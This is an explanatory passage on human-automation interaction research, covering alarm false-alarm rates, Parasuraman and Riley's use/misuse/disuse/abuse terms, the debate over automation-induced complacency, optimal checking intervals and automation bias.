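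Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a sensitivity (d′) of 4.38 and a threshold of 2.05, the device detects 99 percent of dangers and gives a false alarm in 2 percent of safe periods. A better sensor raises d′ and can reduce both kinds of error, while moving the threshold reduces one kind and increases the other. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, count among the theory's advantages that it separates accuracy from bias and that researchers can apply it to a person, a machine or the two together.

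A device that detects 99 percent of dangers sounds excellent, but most of its alarms will be false if danger is rare. Suppose there is danger in one of every 1,000 periods. In 100,000 periods there are 100 dangers, and the device detects 99 of them. It also gives 1,998 false alarms in the 99,900 safe periods. Only 99 of its 2,097 alarms, or about 5 percent, are real:

P(danger, given an alarm) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.047

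In a more extreme case from the National Research Council, a device with a sensitivity of 4.65 detects 99.9 percent of dangers and gives false alarms in 5.9 percent of safe periods. If danger is again present in one period in 1,000, only about one alarm in 60 is real. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba noted in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997) that practical constraints make perfect detection difficult even with reliable radar and accurate algorithms.

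### The best setting for the machine and the operator together

Even when some errors are unavoidable, a designer has to choose the threshold at which an alarm sounds. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an operator who works with an automatic monitor, as on a flight deck or in a power station. When the alarm sounds, the operator may examine the readings, decide whether the alarm is right and act. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the monitor the best detection and false alarm rates by itself. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best for the operator and monitor together.

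An invented example shows how this can happen. The device has the sensitivity of 4.38 used above, and there are again 100 dangers in 100,000 periods. The operator has time to check 500 alarms and, if there are more than that, picks which ones to check at random. A check always reveals a danger if there is one, but the operator never notices a danger without an alarm.

| Threshold | Dangers that set off the alarm | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Dangers the operator catches |
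|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Nearly 100 | 9,990 | 1% | 5 |
| Middle | 99 | 1,998 | 5% | 24 |
| High | 90 | 100 | 47% | 90 |

Suppose missing a danger is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. If the device acted on its own, for example by shutting down a machine, the middle threshold would be best. Its errors would be as bad as about 3,000 false alarms, compared with about 10,000 for either of the others. But when an operator has to respond to the alarms, the high threshold is far better, even though the device itself then misses ten dangers instead of one.

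An operator with time for 2,100 checks would catch 99 dangers at the middle threshold and only 90 at the high one. The right setting therefore depends on how busy the operator is. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could achieve large gains by considering the operator's workload when they set the device.

The example leaves out what operators can see for themselves. In Sorkin and Woods's model, the operator and the machine receive imperfect information that partly overlaps. If both depend on the same faulty sensor, the operator will tend to confirm the machine's mistakes, so the operator's check is most useful when it draws on other evidence. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a later study, interprets their analysis to mean that an operator with an alarm may outperform one without only when false alarms are fairly rare.

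All of this comes from a model, and real operators may not behave as it assumes. The National Research Council describes an experiment by Getty and colleagues (1995) that tested one part of the argument. People responded to a visual alert while doing a tracking task, with bonuses for doing both well and penalties for doing either badly. As the share of alerts that were real fell from 75 to 25 percent, they responded more and more slowly to the real ones. Even 25 percent is far higher than the 5 percent in the example, so the experiment may understate how slowly people react to rare dangers. Responding slowly may also have been reasonable, since they stood to lose money if they neglected the tracking for a false alert.

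Making a device less sensitive to avoid false alarms has its own risks. Software on a DC-9 made the wind shear warning less sensitive while the wing flaps were moving, which reduced nuisance alarms. As a result, the warning did not sound when the aircraft met a severe microburst, or downward burst of air, at Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1994.

Farber and Paley argued in 1993 that a collision warning for cars could give too few false alarms. In a lifetime, a driver may have only one or two rear-end collisions serious enough to report to the police. If the alarm sounded only before those, it would be so unfamiliar that the driver might not react in time. They speculated that the ideal device would also sound when a collision was possible but the driver would probably avoid it anyway.

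Sorkin and colleagues had proposed a related idea in 1988, the "likelihood alarm", which gives different signals for different degrees of danger. A busy operator can put off checking a weak signal without learning to ignore a strong one. This makes better use of the operator's time, but if the danger is rare enough, most strong signals will also be false.

### Distrust in the pulp mills

Operators sometimes reject automation that controls a process, not just automation that monitors it. The standard example comes from Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard professor of organisational behaviour, who studied eight American-run workplaces, including three pulp mills, as they introduced computers. Lee and See took their case of the paper-mill operators from her book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988).

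Management Today's *I wouldn't bank on IT* (1988), a review of Zuboff's book, describes what she called a "crisis of trust" in the mills. Workers who used to walk the floors now sat in front of screens, unsure what the symbols meant or what pressing a button had done. One engineer explained that an operator who sees a dash on the screen has to connect it with a room 25 feet square and 24 feet high, full of pulp. Some operators watched the floors on closed-circuit television.

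Zuboff attributed part of the problem to a change in the skills the work required. Operators had known the process through their senses and by handling the equipment, and they could seldom put that knowledge into words. With a computer between them and the equipment, they had to infer what was happening from numbers, and they kept wondering whether they had done anything at all.

This kind of doubt differs from a belief that the controller works badly, and calling it "distrust of automation" would hide the difference. An operator may think a controller is excellent and still want to open a valve by hand, because they can't otherwise be sure that it is open. A more accurate controller would not change that operator's mind, but a camera or a second gauge might.

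The doubts also did not last everywhere. Operators at one mill eventually used the computer to turn their old guesses about costs into exact figures. The most advanced mill had the opposite problem. Its operators lost concentration so badly that managers told them to write logs of their work, although everyone knew the computer made the logs unnecessary. Bainbridge had doubted this remedy five years earlier.

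Observing and interviewing people, as Zuboff did, is a good way to find out why operators resist a machine, but it cannot show how common the resistance was or how much it reduced production. The reviewer in Management Today also complained that Zuboff gave too much weight to managers' wish to keep their authority and too little to the need to make a profit.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

By the mid-1990s, researchers had evidence that operators neglected alarms, rejected automatic controllers and failed to watch autopilots, but they had no common vocabulary for these behaviors. Parasuraman and Riley, who worked at the Honeywell Technology Center in Minneapolis, supplied one with four terms in their 1997 review, *Humans and Automation*.

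| Term | Meaning | Main causes or influences |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The operator chooses to switch automation on or off | Trust, workload and risk |
| Misuse | The operator relies on automation too much | High workload, the level and consistency of the automation's reliability, indicators that are hard to notice |
| Disuse | The operator neglects or underuses automation | False alarms, often because designers overlooked how rare the danger is |
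| Abuse | Designers automate functions, and managers introduce them, without due regard for the effect on people's performance | A focus on what is technically possible or saves money |

Parasuraman and Riley thought operators' use of automation was hard to predict because the influences on it interact and people differ greatly. In a flight simulator study by Riley and colleagues (1993), for example, pilots named workload and the urgency of the situation as the two most important reasons for choosing automation. Yet when experimenters made tasks harder, neither pilots nor other participants chose automation much more often. The National Research Council suggests that workload may matter only when it stays high for a long time.

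Using an aid can also add work. An operator who is unsure of a computer's solution may produce another by hand, compare the two and choose one. If the aid offers no obvious advantage, it is easier to leave it off and do the task alone. An operator who is overconfident in their own ability is especially likely to do so.

Misuse includes both the poor monitoring found in the missed-failure experiments and a decision bias called automation bias. In 1996, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described how people let an automatic cue replace their own search for information. They may then overlook a problem because the automation did not report it, or follow a wrong instruction because the automation gave it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to over-rely on a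 system's output. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

#### Blame for designers and managers

The term "abuse" moves part of the blame away from the operator. Parasuraman and Riley argued that designers who automate whatever they can leave the operator with a role that nobody planned, which encourages both misuse and disuse. For example, a manager might install an automatic controller and then give its operator two more machines to run. If the operator misses a fault in the controller, an investigator could call that misuse, but the manager's decision made it likely. Similarly, a designer may cause disuse by setting an alarm's threshold very low so that nobody can blame the device for a missed danger.

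Automation can also leave an operator unable to correct a designer's mistake. Parasuraman and Riley discussed sensors that keep certain aircraft controls locked until there is weight on the wheels. If such a sensor fails, it can block the pilot just when he or she needs to intervene. As an example of a manager's decision, they cited a policy against manual control in bad weather, which had contributed to a collision between transit trains.

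An accident that Wiener and Curry described in 1980 shows how a designer's error and an operator's error can combine. Some twin-engine aircraft have a device that detects a loss of power on takeoff and turns the dead engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air. It is meant to keep the crew from shutting down the wrong engine. On a flight from Los Angeles, a broken hose set off the device on the right-hand engine, which was working. The crew then shut down the left-hand engine, which was also working, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific. People died. Investigators later found that such false activations were not unusual on that type of aircraft.

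"Abuse" is the least precise of the four terms. It describes decisions about which machines to build and install, whereas misuse and disuse describe what operators do with them. Parasuraman and Riley's definition also depends on what counts as "due regard". A designer who tested an alarm with a hundred pilots may still not have foreseen how pilots would treat it after ten years of false alarms.

### What was new in 1997

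Much of this restated ideas from the 1980s. Wiener and Curry had already compared false alarms to the boy who cried wolf and asked whether engineers should automate everything they could. Bainbridge had described operators left with the tasks designers could not automate. Participants in the 1983 workshop had discussed operators who intervene too little or too much. Muir had considered each combination of trust or distrust with a good or bad machine.

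Misuse and disuse, however, refer to what operators do, while Muir's overtrust and distrust refer to their attitudes. Either behavior can occur without the matching attitude, although Lee and See describe the two pairs as parallel. The operator who left a sticking valve controller on for lack of time might have been misusing it without overtrusting it. An operator in one of Zuboff's mills who trusted the controller but wanted to feel the valve move could be an example of disuse without distrust.

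The review's newer material, mostly from 1990s research, included the finding that people monitor automation less well when its reliability is constant, work on automation bias, and the use of base rates to explain why operators neglect even sensitive alarms. Parasuraman and Riley also treated designers' and managers' choices as causes of misuse and disuse, which gave investigators a reason to look beyond the person who last operated the controls.

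### Calling reliance wrong after the event

Both terms assume that somebody knows how much reliance would have been right. This seems easy to judge after an accident, when everyone knows whether the alarm was real, but the operator did not know that at the time. In the base-rate example, an operator who ignores every alarm is right about 20 times for each time they are wrong. Nobody investigates the 20 correct decisions, and an investigator who sees only the wrong one will probably call it disuse.

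Whether ignoring the alarm was a mistake depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a needless response, which the operator can judge beforehand. Since there are about 20 false alarms for every real one, the operator should respond to all of them if a missed danger is more than about 20 times as bad as a needless response. A pilot who hears a ground-proximity warning should therefore climb, since a crash is far worse than 20 unnecessary climbs, and ignoring the warning is disuse even if it turns out to be false. If the alarm only reports that a storage tank may need refilling early, and each check interrupts more important work, an operator may be right to ignore it. In that case, ignoring it is not disuse, even if the tank does need refilling.

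Counts of misuse have the same problem as judgments of complacency. According to the National Research Council, Mosier and colleagues (1994) examined aviation incidents in which they suspected overreliance on automation and found a probable failure of monitoring in 77 percent of them. But an analyst may suspect overreliance because the crew failed to notice something.

Lee and See's later definitions do not remove the difficulty, because they describe misuse as failures that occur when people rely on automation inappropriately, and disuse as failures that occur when people reject its capabilities. When the crew at Denver got a stall warning, they had a split second to choose between a probable accident on the runway and a takeoff in an aircraft that might not fly. Wiener and Curry thought the crew had little choice but to treat the warning as real, yet by the result alone, the crew relied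 on it too much.

Operators can make such choices well only if they know roughly how often an alarm is false and how much harm a missed danger would do. The National Research Council therefore suggested telling users that false alarms are inevitable when the danger is rare.

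## The dispute over whether complacency explains anything, 2000 to the present

An operator can be right to ignore an alarm that is usually false, or to check a reliable controller only occasionally. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, used this point to criticise the research on complacency. Wiener had asked in 1981 whether the term was useful. Moray and Inagaki argued that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even an operator who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some failures. To test for complacency, they argued, researchers need to compare how often an operator checks with the best possible rate of checking.

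Moray developed the argument in 2003. In his terms, a "eutactic" operator checks at the best rate, a complacent operator less often, and a sceptical operator more often. By these definitions, a complacent operator may by luck miss no failures, while a eutactic one may miss several.

### What a missed failure shows

Suppose a gauge shows a failure for ten seconds and then returns to normal. A careful operator with other tasks can look at it only once every 20 seconds and will catch half of the failures. Nobody with the same workload could do better. A lax operator looks every 40 seconds and catches a quarter.

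If half of all operators are careful and half are lax, learning that an operator missed a failure raises the chance that the operator is lax only from 50 to 60 percent. An investigator would need a long series of misses, or a record of where the operator looked, to tell a lax operator from a careful one with any confidence.

Operators may miss a signal even when they look at the right moment. SKYbrary, a reference site on aviation safety, points out that detecting a signal depends on how clearly it stands out and on how much evidence a person wants before acting. An operator who checks a gauge might see the pointer near the edge of its normal range, decide, perhaps wrongly, that it is probably still normal, and move on.

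Moray and Inagaki also objected to the blame implied by the word "complacency". In a passage quoted by Aerossurance, they wrote that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". In the example, if the gauge held the abnormal reading until someone acknowledged it, even the lax operator would catch every failure.

### How often an operator should check

Researchers had tried to find the best rate of checking long before this dispute. In 1970, Sheridan published a procedure for calculating how long a supervisor should wait between looks at a process to get the highest payoff. He assumed that the supervisor resets the controls after each look, using the best information available. Each look subtracts from the payoff, but the last reading becomes more out of date as the supervisor waits.

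Engineers who plan the inspection of machines face a similar problem. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* defines the best schedule as the one that minimises the cost of checking plus the expected loss from undetected failures. The following simplified version is only an illustration. It uses three quantities:

- c is the cost of one check.
- λ is the average number of failures per hour.
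- k is the cost of each hour that a failure goes unnoticed.

An operator who checks every T hours spends c/T per hour on checking. A failure can happen at any point between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval, or T/2 hours, as *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also finds. Failures therefore cost λ × k × T/2 per hour, and the total is:

cost per hour = c/T + kλT/2

Checking less often reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where a small change in T makes no difference to it, which means that its derivative is zero:

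−c/T² + kλ/2 = 0, so T = √(2c/(kλ))

Suppose each check carries a penalty of 1 and each hour of unnoticed failure a penalty of 50. If a machine fails once in 100 hours on average (λ = 0.01), the operator should check it every 2 hours. If it fails once in 10,000 hours (λ = 0.0001), the best interval is 20 hours. The table gives the penalty per hour for each interval and machine.

| | Check every 2 hours | Check every 20 hours |
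|---|---|---|
| Fails once in 100 hours | 1.00 | 5.05 |
| Fails once in 10,000 hours | 0.51 | 0.10 |

Checking the reliable machine as often as the unreliable one costs about five times as much as necessary, so an operator who checks it a tenth as often is behaving correctly. But when the reliable machine fails, the failure goes unnoticed for ten hours on average, compared with one hour for the other machine. An investigator who knew only about the ten-hour delay would probably call the operator complacent.

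#### Limits of the formula

The formula is an approximation that works well when checks are cheap. *Further Approximate Optimum Inspection Intervals* (Leung, 2005) describes a model in which a failure stops production until the next inspection. If replacing the machine costs nothing, the model's exact condition gives the unreliable machine above an interval of 2.01 hours, compared with the formula's 2.

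The approximation is poor when inspections are expensive, as one of Leung's examples shows. A machine earns $1,000 a day, fails once in 100 days on average and costs $5,000 to replace. If an inspection costs $90,000, the best interval between inspections is 467 days, but the square-root formula, adjusted for the cost of replacement, gives 138. If an inspection costs $100, which is more like a glance at a gauge, the best interval is 4.66 days and the formula is nearly right.

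A more serious difficulty is that the right rate of checking depends on values that people may dispute. If an unnoticed hour costs 5,000 instead of 50, the operator should check the unreliable machine every 12 minutes. After an accident, people know how much the failure cost and may demand more frequent checks than anyone would have thought reasonable the day before.

The operator may not know the failure rate either. Someone who has seen a machine run for 1,000 hours without a failure cannot tell whether it fails once in 10,000 hours or once in 1,000, because the chance of seeing no failures in that time is 90 percent in the first case and 37 percent in the second. Yet the best interval between checks is 20 hours in the first case and about 6 in the second. For an unknown probability of failure, *Optimum Checking Schedules* also gives a minimax solution, a schedule that keeps the worst expected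 cost as low as possible.

Moderate errors in the checking rate do little harm. An operator who checks the unreliable machine every three hours instead of every two raises the cost by only about 8 percent. Calling that complacency would be harsh, so a researcher also has to decide how far below the best rate an operator must fall to count as complacent.

#### People who checked too often

*Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972) compared people's choices with the best strategy in a task that gave them no reliable machine to trust. Participants predicted a randomly varying signal at their own pace. Their score combined a penalty for taking samples with the squared error of their predictions. They tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when long intervals were part of the best strategy.

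These people checked too often, which is the opposite of complacency. They had no automation to rely on, so the result does not show how they would have supervised a good controller. Still, an experimenter cannot assume that people who depart from the best rate of checking will check too little.

Sheridan and Rouse also worked out what kind of task would have made each person's choices nearly optimal. By the same method, the formula above implies that an operator who checks the reliable machine every 2 hours is acting as if it failed 100 times as often as it does, or as if an hour of unnoticed failure did 100 times as much harm. The choice alone does not show whether the operator distrusts the machine or is unusually worried about the consequences.

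### The standard applied to the flight task

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a model of the best way to divide attention in a simulated flight task with several parts, one of them automated. The best strategy did not depend on the automation's reliability, which seems to contradict the square-root formula.

A fixed deadline could produce this result. In the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants had ten seconds to notice a failure, and a later look did not count. Looking twice as often therefore takes twice the effort and catches twice as many failures, up to one look every ten seconds, which catches them all. If looking is worth the effort at all, the best plan is to look every ten seconds, whether the automation misses two malfunctions in ten minutes or seven. The square-root formula applies when harm builds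 up gradually, as when a vat slowly overfills.

When the model was applied to earlier data, it showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. But their monitoring improved over time, and the paper concludes that this does not fit a complacency explanation. If success makes people complacent, their monitoring should get worse as successes accumulate.

This is good evidence that complacency is not the whole explanation, but it does not rule complacency out. Participants were also getting better at the other tasks, which would have freed some of their attention for the gauges. Practice could then have hidden a growing tendency to take the automation for granted.

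The comparison between constant and changing reliability stands up to Moray and Inagaki's objection better than a simple count of misses does. Both groups had the same tasks and deadline. People with changing reliability caught more failures without neglecting their other work, so people with constant reliability could apparently have done so too. But the constant-reliability group may have saved some effort, which the scores do not measure. Detection counts also do not show whether this group looked at the gauges less often or looked just as often and noticed less.

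### The charge that complacency is a folk model

Moray and Inagaki wanted researchers to measure complacency properly. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, doubted that the concept was scientific. They used automation-induced complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation that researchers treat as scientific.

Their first objection was that such explanations replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that researchers can measure. SKYbrary lists labels that writers have equated with complacency, including overconfidence, self-satisfaction, a low index of suspicion and a loss of situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you). An investigator who explains complacency by self-satisfaction, for instance, has not explained how feeling satisfied makes a pilot stop looking.

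Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that no observation can prove folk models wrong. If a crew skips a check and misses a fault, an investigator may call the crew complacent. If the crew makes the check but still misses the fault, the investigator can say that they made it complacently, without really paying attention, and nothing in the record could then show otherwise.

This criticism is right about many accident investigations but too sweeping when applied to the experiments. Thackray and Touchstone predicted that people with an automated aid would miss more conflicts, and their results did not support this. Parasuraman and colleagues predicted that constant reliability would make monitoring worse, and they would have been wrong if both groups had done equally well. The hypothesis can be falsified, since it has already failed one test, although its supporters can always blame an unsuitable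 task.

#### Complacency on the railway

Finally, Dekker and Hollnagel objected that people easily apply folk models to situations they were never meant for. Aerossurance describes a possible example, an investigation of railway track workers. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified the causes of incidents going back to 2005 in which people were working close to moving trains. "Complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75 percent of cases.

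Before one near miss, near Doncaster in May 2015, a team had walked back from its work site while trains were running and had met no trouble. The team assumed it could safely do the same after lunch. All its members later agreed that complacency had played a part.

These workers were not monitoring an automatic system, so experiments with gauges and joysticks are weak evidence about why they took the risk. Calling both cases "complacency" makes it easy to overlook this difference and to prescribe the same remedy, although varying a machine's reliability or returning tasks to manual control would not help people walking beside a track.

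Gemma Innes-Jones of LR Scandpower proposed in 2012 that investigators should drop the label "complacency" and ask instead whether people failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. The distinction is useful because a clear warning may help the first group, but the second group already knows of the danger. The rail investigators considered this approach and concluded that five of the ten recent near misses they examined might have been prevented if people had perceived the risk better.

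"Risk tolerance" could become another empty label, though, if investigators infer it from the same behaviour it is supposed to explain. They would have to find out separately how dangerous the workers had thought the walk was. Asking them after a near miss with a train is a poor way to do this, because the experience has changed their view of the danger.

### The reply of 2008

In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens responded to criticism from Dekker and Hollnagel and to a 2002 article by Dekker and David Woods. They defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They cited a large body of experiments on each and argued that researchers can define the concepts by how they measure them.

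The studies of the 1990s support much of this for trust. Operators' trust ratings fell when a pump developed a fault and recovered gradually after it worked again, so the ratings responded to the pump's actual performance. But a concept can be measurable without explaining much, and Patton found that trust ratings are poor predictors of who will switch a machine on.

Complacency was not one of the three concepts. It is related to trust, since people tend to look less at automation they trust, but evidence that trust can be measured does not establish how much checking would have been enough. The reply is therefore a stronger defense of trust than of complacency.

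Other researchers had already tried to explain the laboratory effect without invoking a vague state of mind. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a computer model built from a network of simple connected units. The network has no feeling of self-satisfaction, yet it accounts for the basic complacency effect, so the effect does not depend on such a feeling. The model also accounts for the effects of changing reliability, task complexity and periodically returning control to the operator.

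A model of this kind meets part of Dekker and Hollnagel's demand, because it replaces a label with a mechanism that evidence could disprove. However, it accounted for findings that were already known, and correctly predicting new results would be stronger evidence. It also cannot show whether a particular crew was complacent on a particular flight.

### Attention and automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, a psychologist in Berlin, reviewed the experiments. They defined complacency as monitoring an automatic system less often than some standard or best rate, with an observable effect on performance. With this definition they accepted Moray and Inagaki's main point, although most of the experiments they reviewed had not established the best rate.

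They explain complacency in terms of attention. It appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. An operator who expects the automated controller to manage without help shifts attention from its gauges to the manual work, which nobody else will do. This fits the two 1993 experiments, in which the effect disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch.

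It also makes complacency harder to tell apart from sensible behaviour. In the square-root formula, a heavier workload increases the loss from each check, because looking at one thing means neglecting another. If that loss quadruples, the best interval between checks doubles. Some of the drop in checking under a heavy workload may therefore be what a good operator should do.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. This weakens the objection that the effect occurs only in students who have just learned a computer game. It also fits their account, since people who practice with a reliable controller mostly learn that it works.

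#### Errors of omission and commission

Earlier researchers had mostly studied complacency separately from automation bias. People with this bias make errors of omission, when they fail to act because the automation gave no warning, and errors of commission, when they follow its incorrect advice.

Suppose a computer in a chemical plant diagnoses faults and recommends repairs. If a pipe leaks, the computer gives no warning, and the operator does not notice the pressure falling, the operator has made an error of omission, which closely resembles a miss in the flight task. If the computer wrongly reports a leak and recommends closing a valve, and the operator closes it although the pressure gauge is normal, the operator has made an error of commission.

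An operator might close the valve for several reasons. The operator may have thought it unnecessary to look at the gauge, in which case the error comes from the same lack of checking as complacency. The operator may also have looked at the gauge without taking in the reading, or noticed that it was normal but believed the computer instead. In that last case, the operator has not failed to monitor. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias, which researchers had treated as a special case of bias in decisions, also depends on attention. They saw automation bias and complacency as overlapping but not identical.

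Their review found automation bias in beginners and experts, and in both individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the kinds of training researchers had tried by 2010. But if it is even roughly right, the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias will not be enough to protect them from it. A second, independent reading or more time to check might help more than reminding overseers of the bias.

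In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, complacency and bias depend on how the person, the situation and the automation interact, and experience changes both over time. Because the machine usually works, an operator who skips a check usually suffers no harm and has less reason to check next time. Noticing a failure gives the operator more reason to check. The model predicts when checking should decline and when it should recover, which makes it more testable than the claim that an operator "became complacent".

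#### Evidence from eye movements

Eye-tracking lets researchers count operators' looks directly instead of inferring them from errors. In 2005, Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman reported on air traffic controllers whose automated aid had overlooked a conflict. They found that the controllers who also missed the conflict had looked at the radar display relatively little. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, and Patton found a similar relationship on average across a few studies. These findings also suggest that people's expectations of a machine affect where they look.

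Such records partly address the charge of circularity. A researcher can count how often each controller looked at the radar in the ten minutes before the aid failed, then test whether that count predicts who notices the failure. Because the count does not depend on the error, the two could turn out to be unrelated.

However, eye movements are an imperfect measure of attention. People can look straight at a reading while thinking about something else, or notice a large change from the corner of an eye. Eye-tracking measures how often operators check, but researchers still need a way to work out how often they should. A controller with a good aid may be right to check less and spend more time on other aircraft.

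### What remains in dispute

The critics did not accept the attention-based account. In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), Dekker objected that a model linking complacency to biased attention and lost awareness was circular. He cited John Flach's 1995 warning that an investigator may infer from an error that a pilot had lost awareness, then give that loss as the cause of the error.

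Dekker also rejected a compromise that Joost de Winter had proposed in 2014, which was that researchers could keep using such concepts if they treated them as operational, defining each concept as whatever its measure records. Dekker replied that this comes close to turning concepts into mathematics, which has to be consistent only with itself and need not represent anything in the world. A complacency score could then be reliable even if it had nothing to do with why aircraft crash.

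The charge of circularity holds if the error is the only evidence of inattention, but not if researchers recorded attention separately, as in the eye-tracking studies. The objection to operational definitions is harder to answer, because a measure has to predict something outside the laboratory before anyone can say it represents a cause of accidents, and most of the evidence comes from simulators.

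The dispute is unresolved, and the critics do not seem to have softened their position. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) borrowed from Bainbridge's title and put the field's name in quotation marks. Yet the two sides are closer on method than on vocabulary. In 2004, Dekker and Hollnagel asked researchers to focus less on uncertain states of mind and more on the characteristics of performance. Moray, Parasuraman and Manzey all defined complacency by one of those characteristics, how often someone checks a gauge.

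Whether the word "complacency" adds anything to such a record depends on having a standard to compare the record with. In an experiment, the researcher sets the payoffs and can calculate the best rate of checking. On a flight deck, that rate is very difficult to define, according to SKYbrary. An airline could instead compare a crew with others flying the same aircraft under a similar workload. If most crews looked at the altitude every minute and one crew looked every ten, the difference would need explaining. But if every crew had stopped including altitude in its regular scan after hours of perfect flying, as the C-130 pilot described, the comparison would show nothing unusual.
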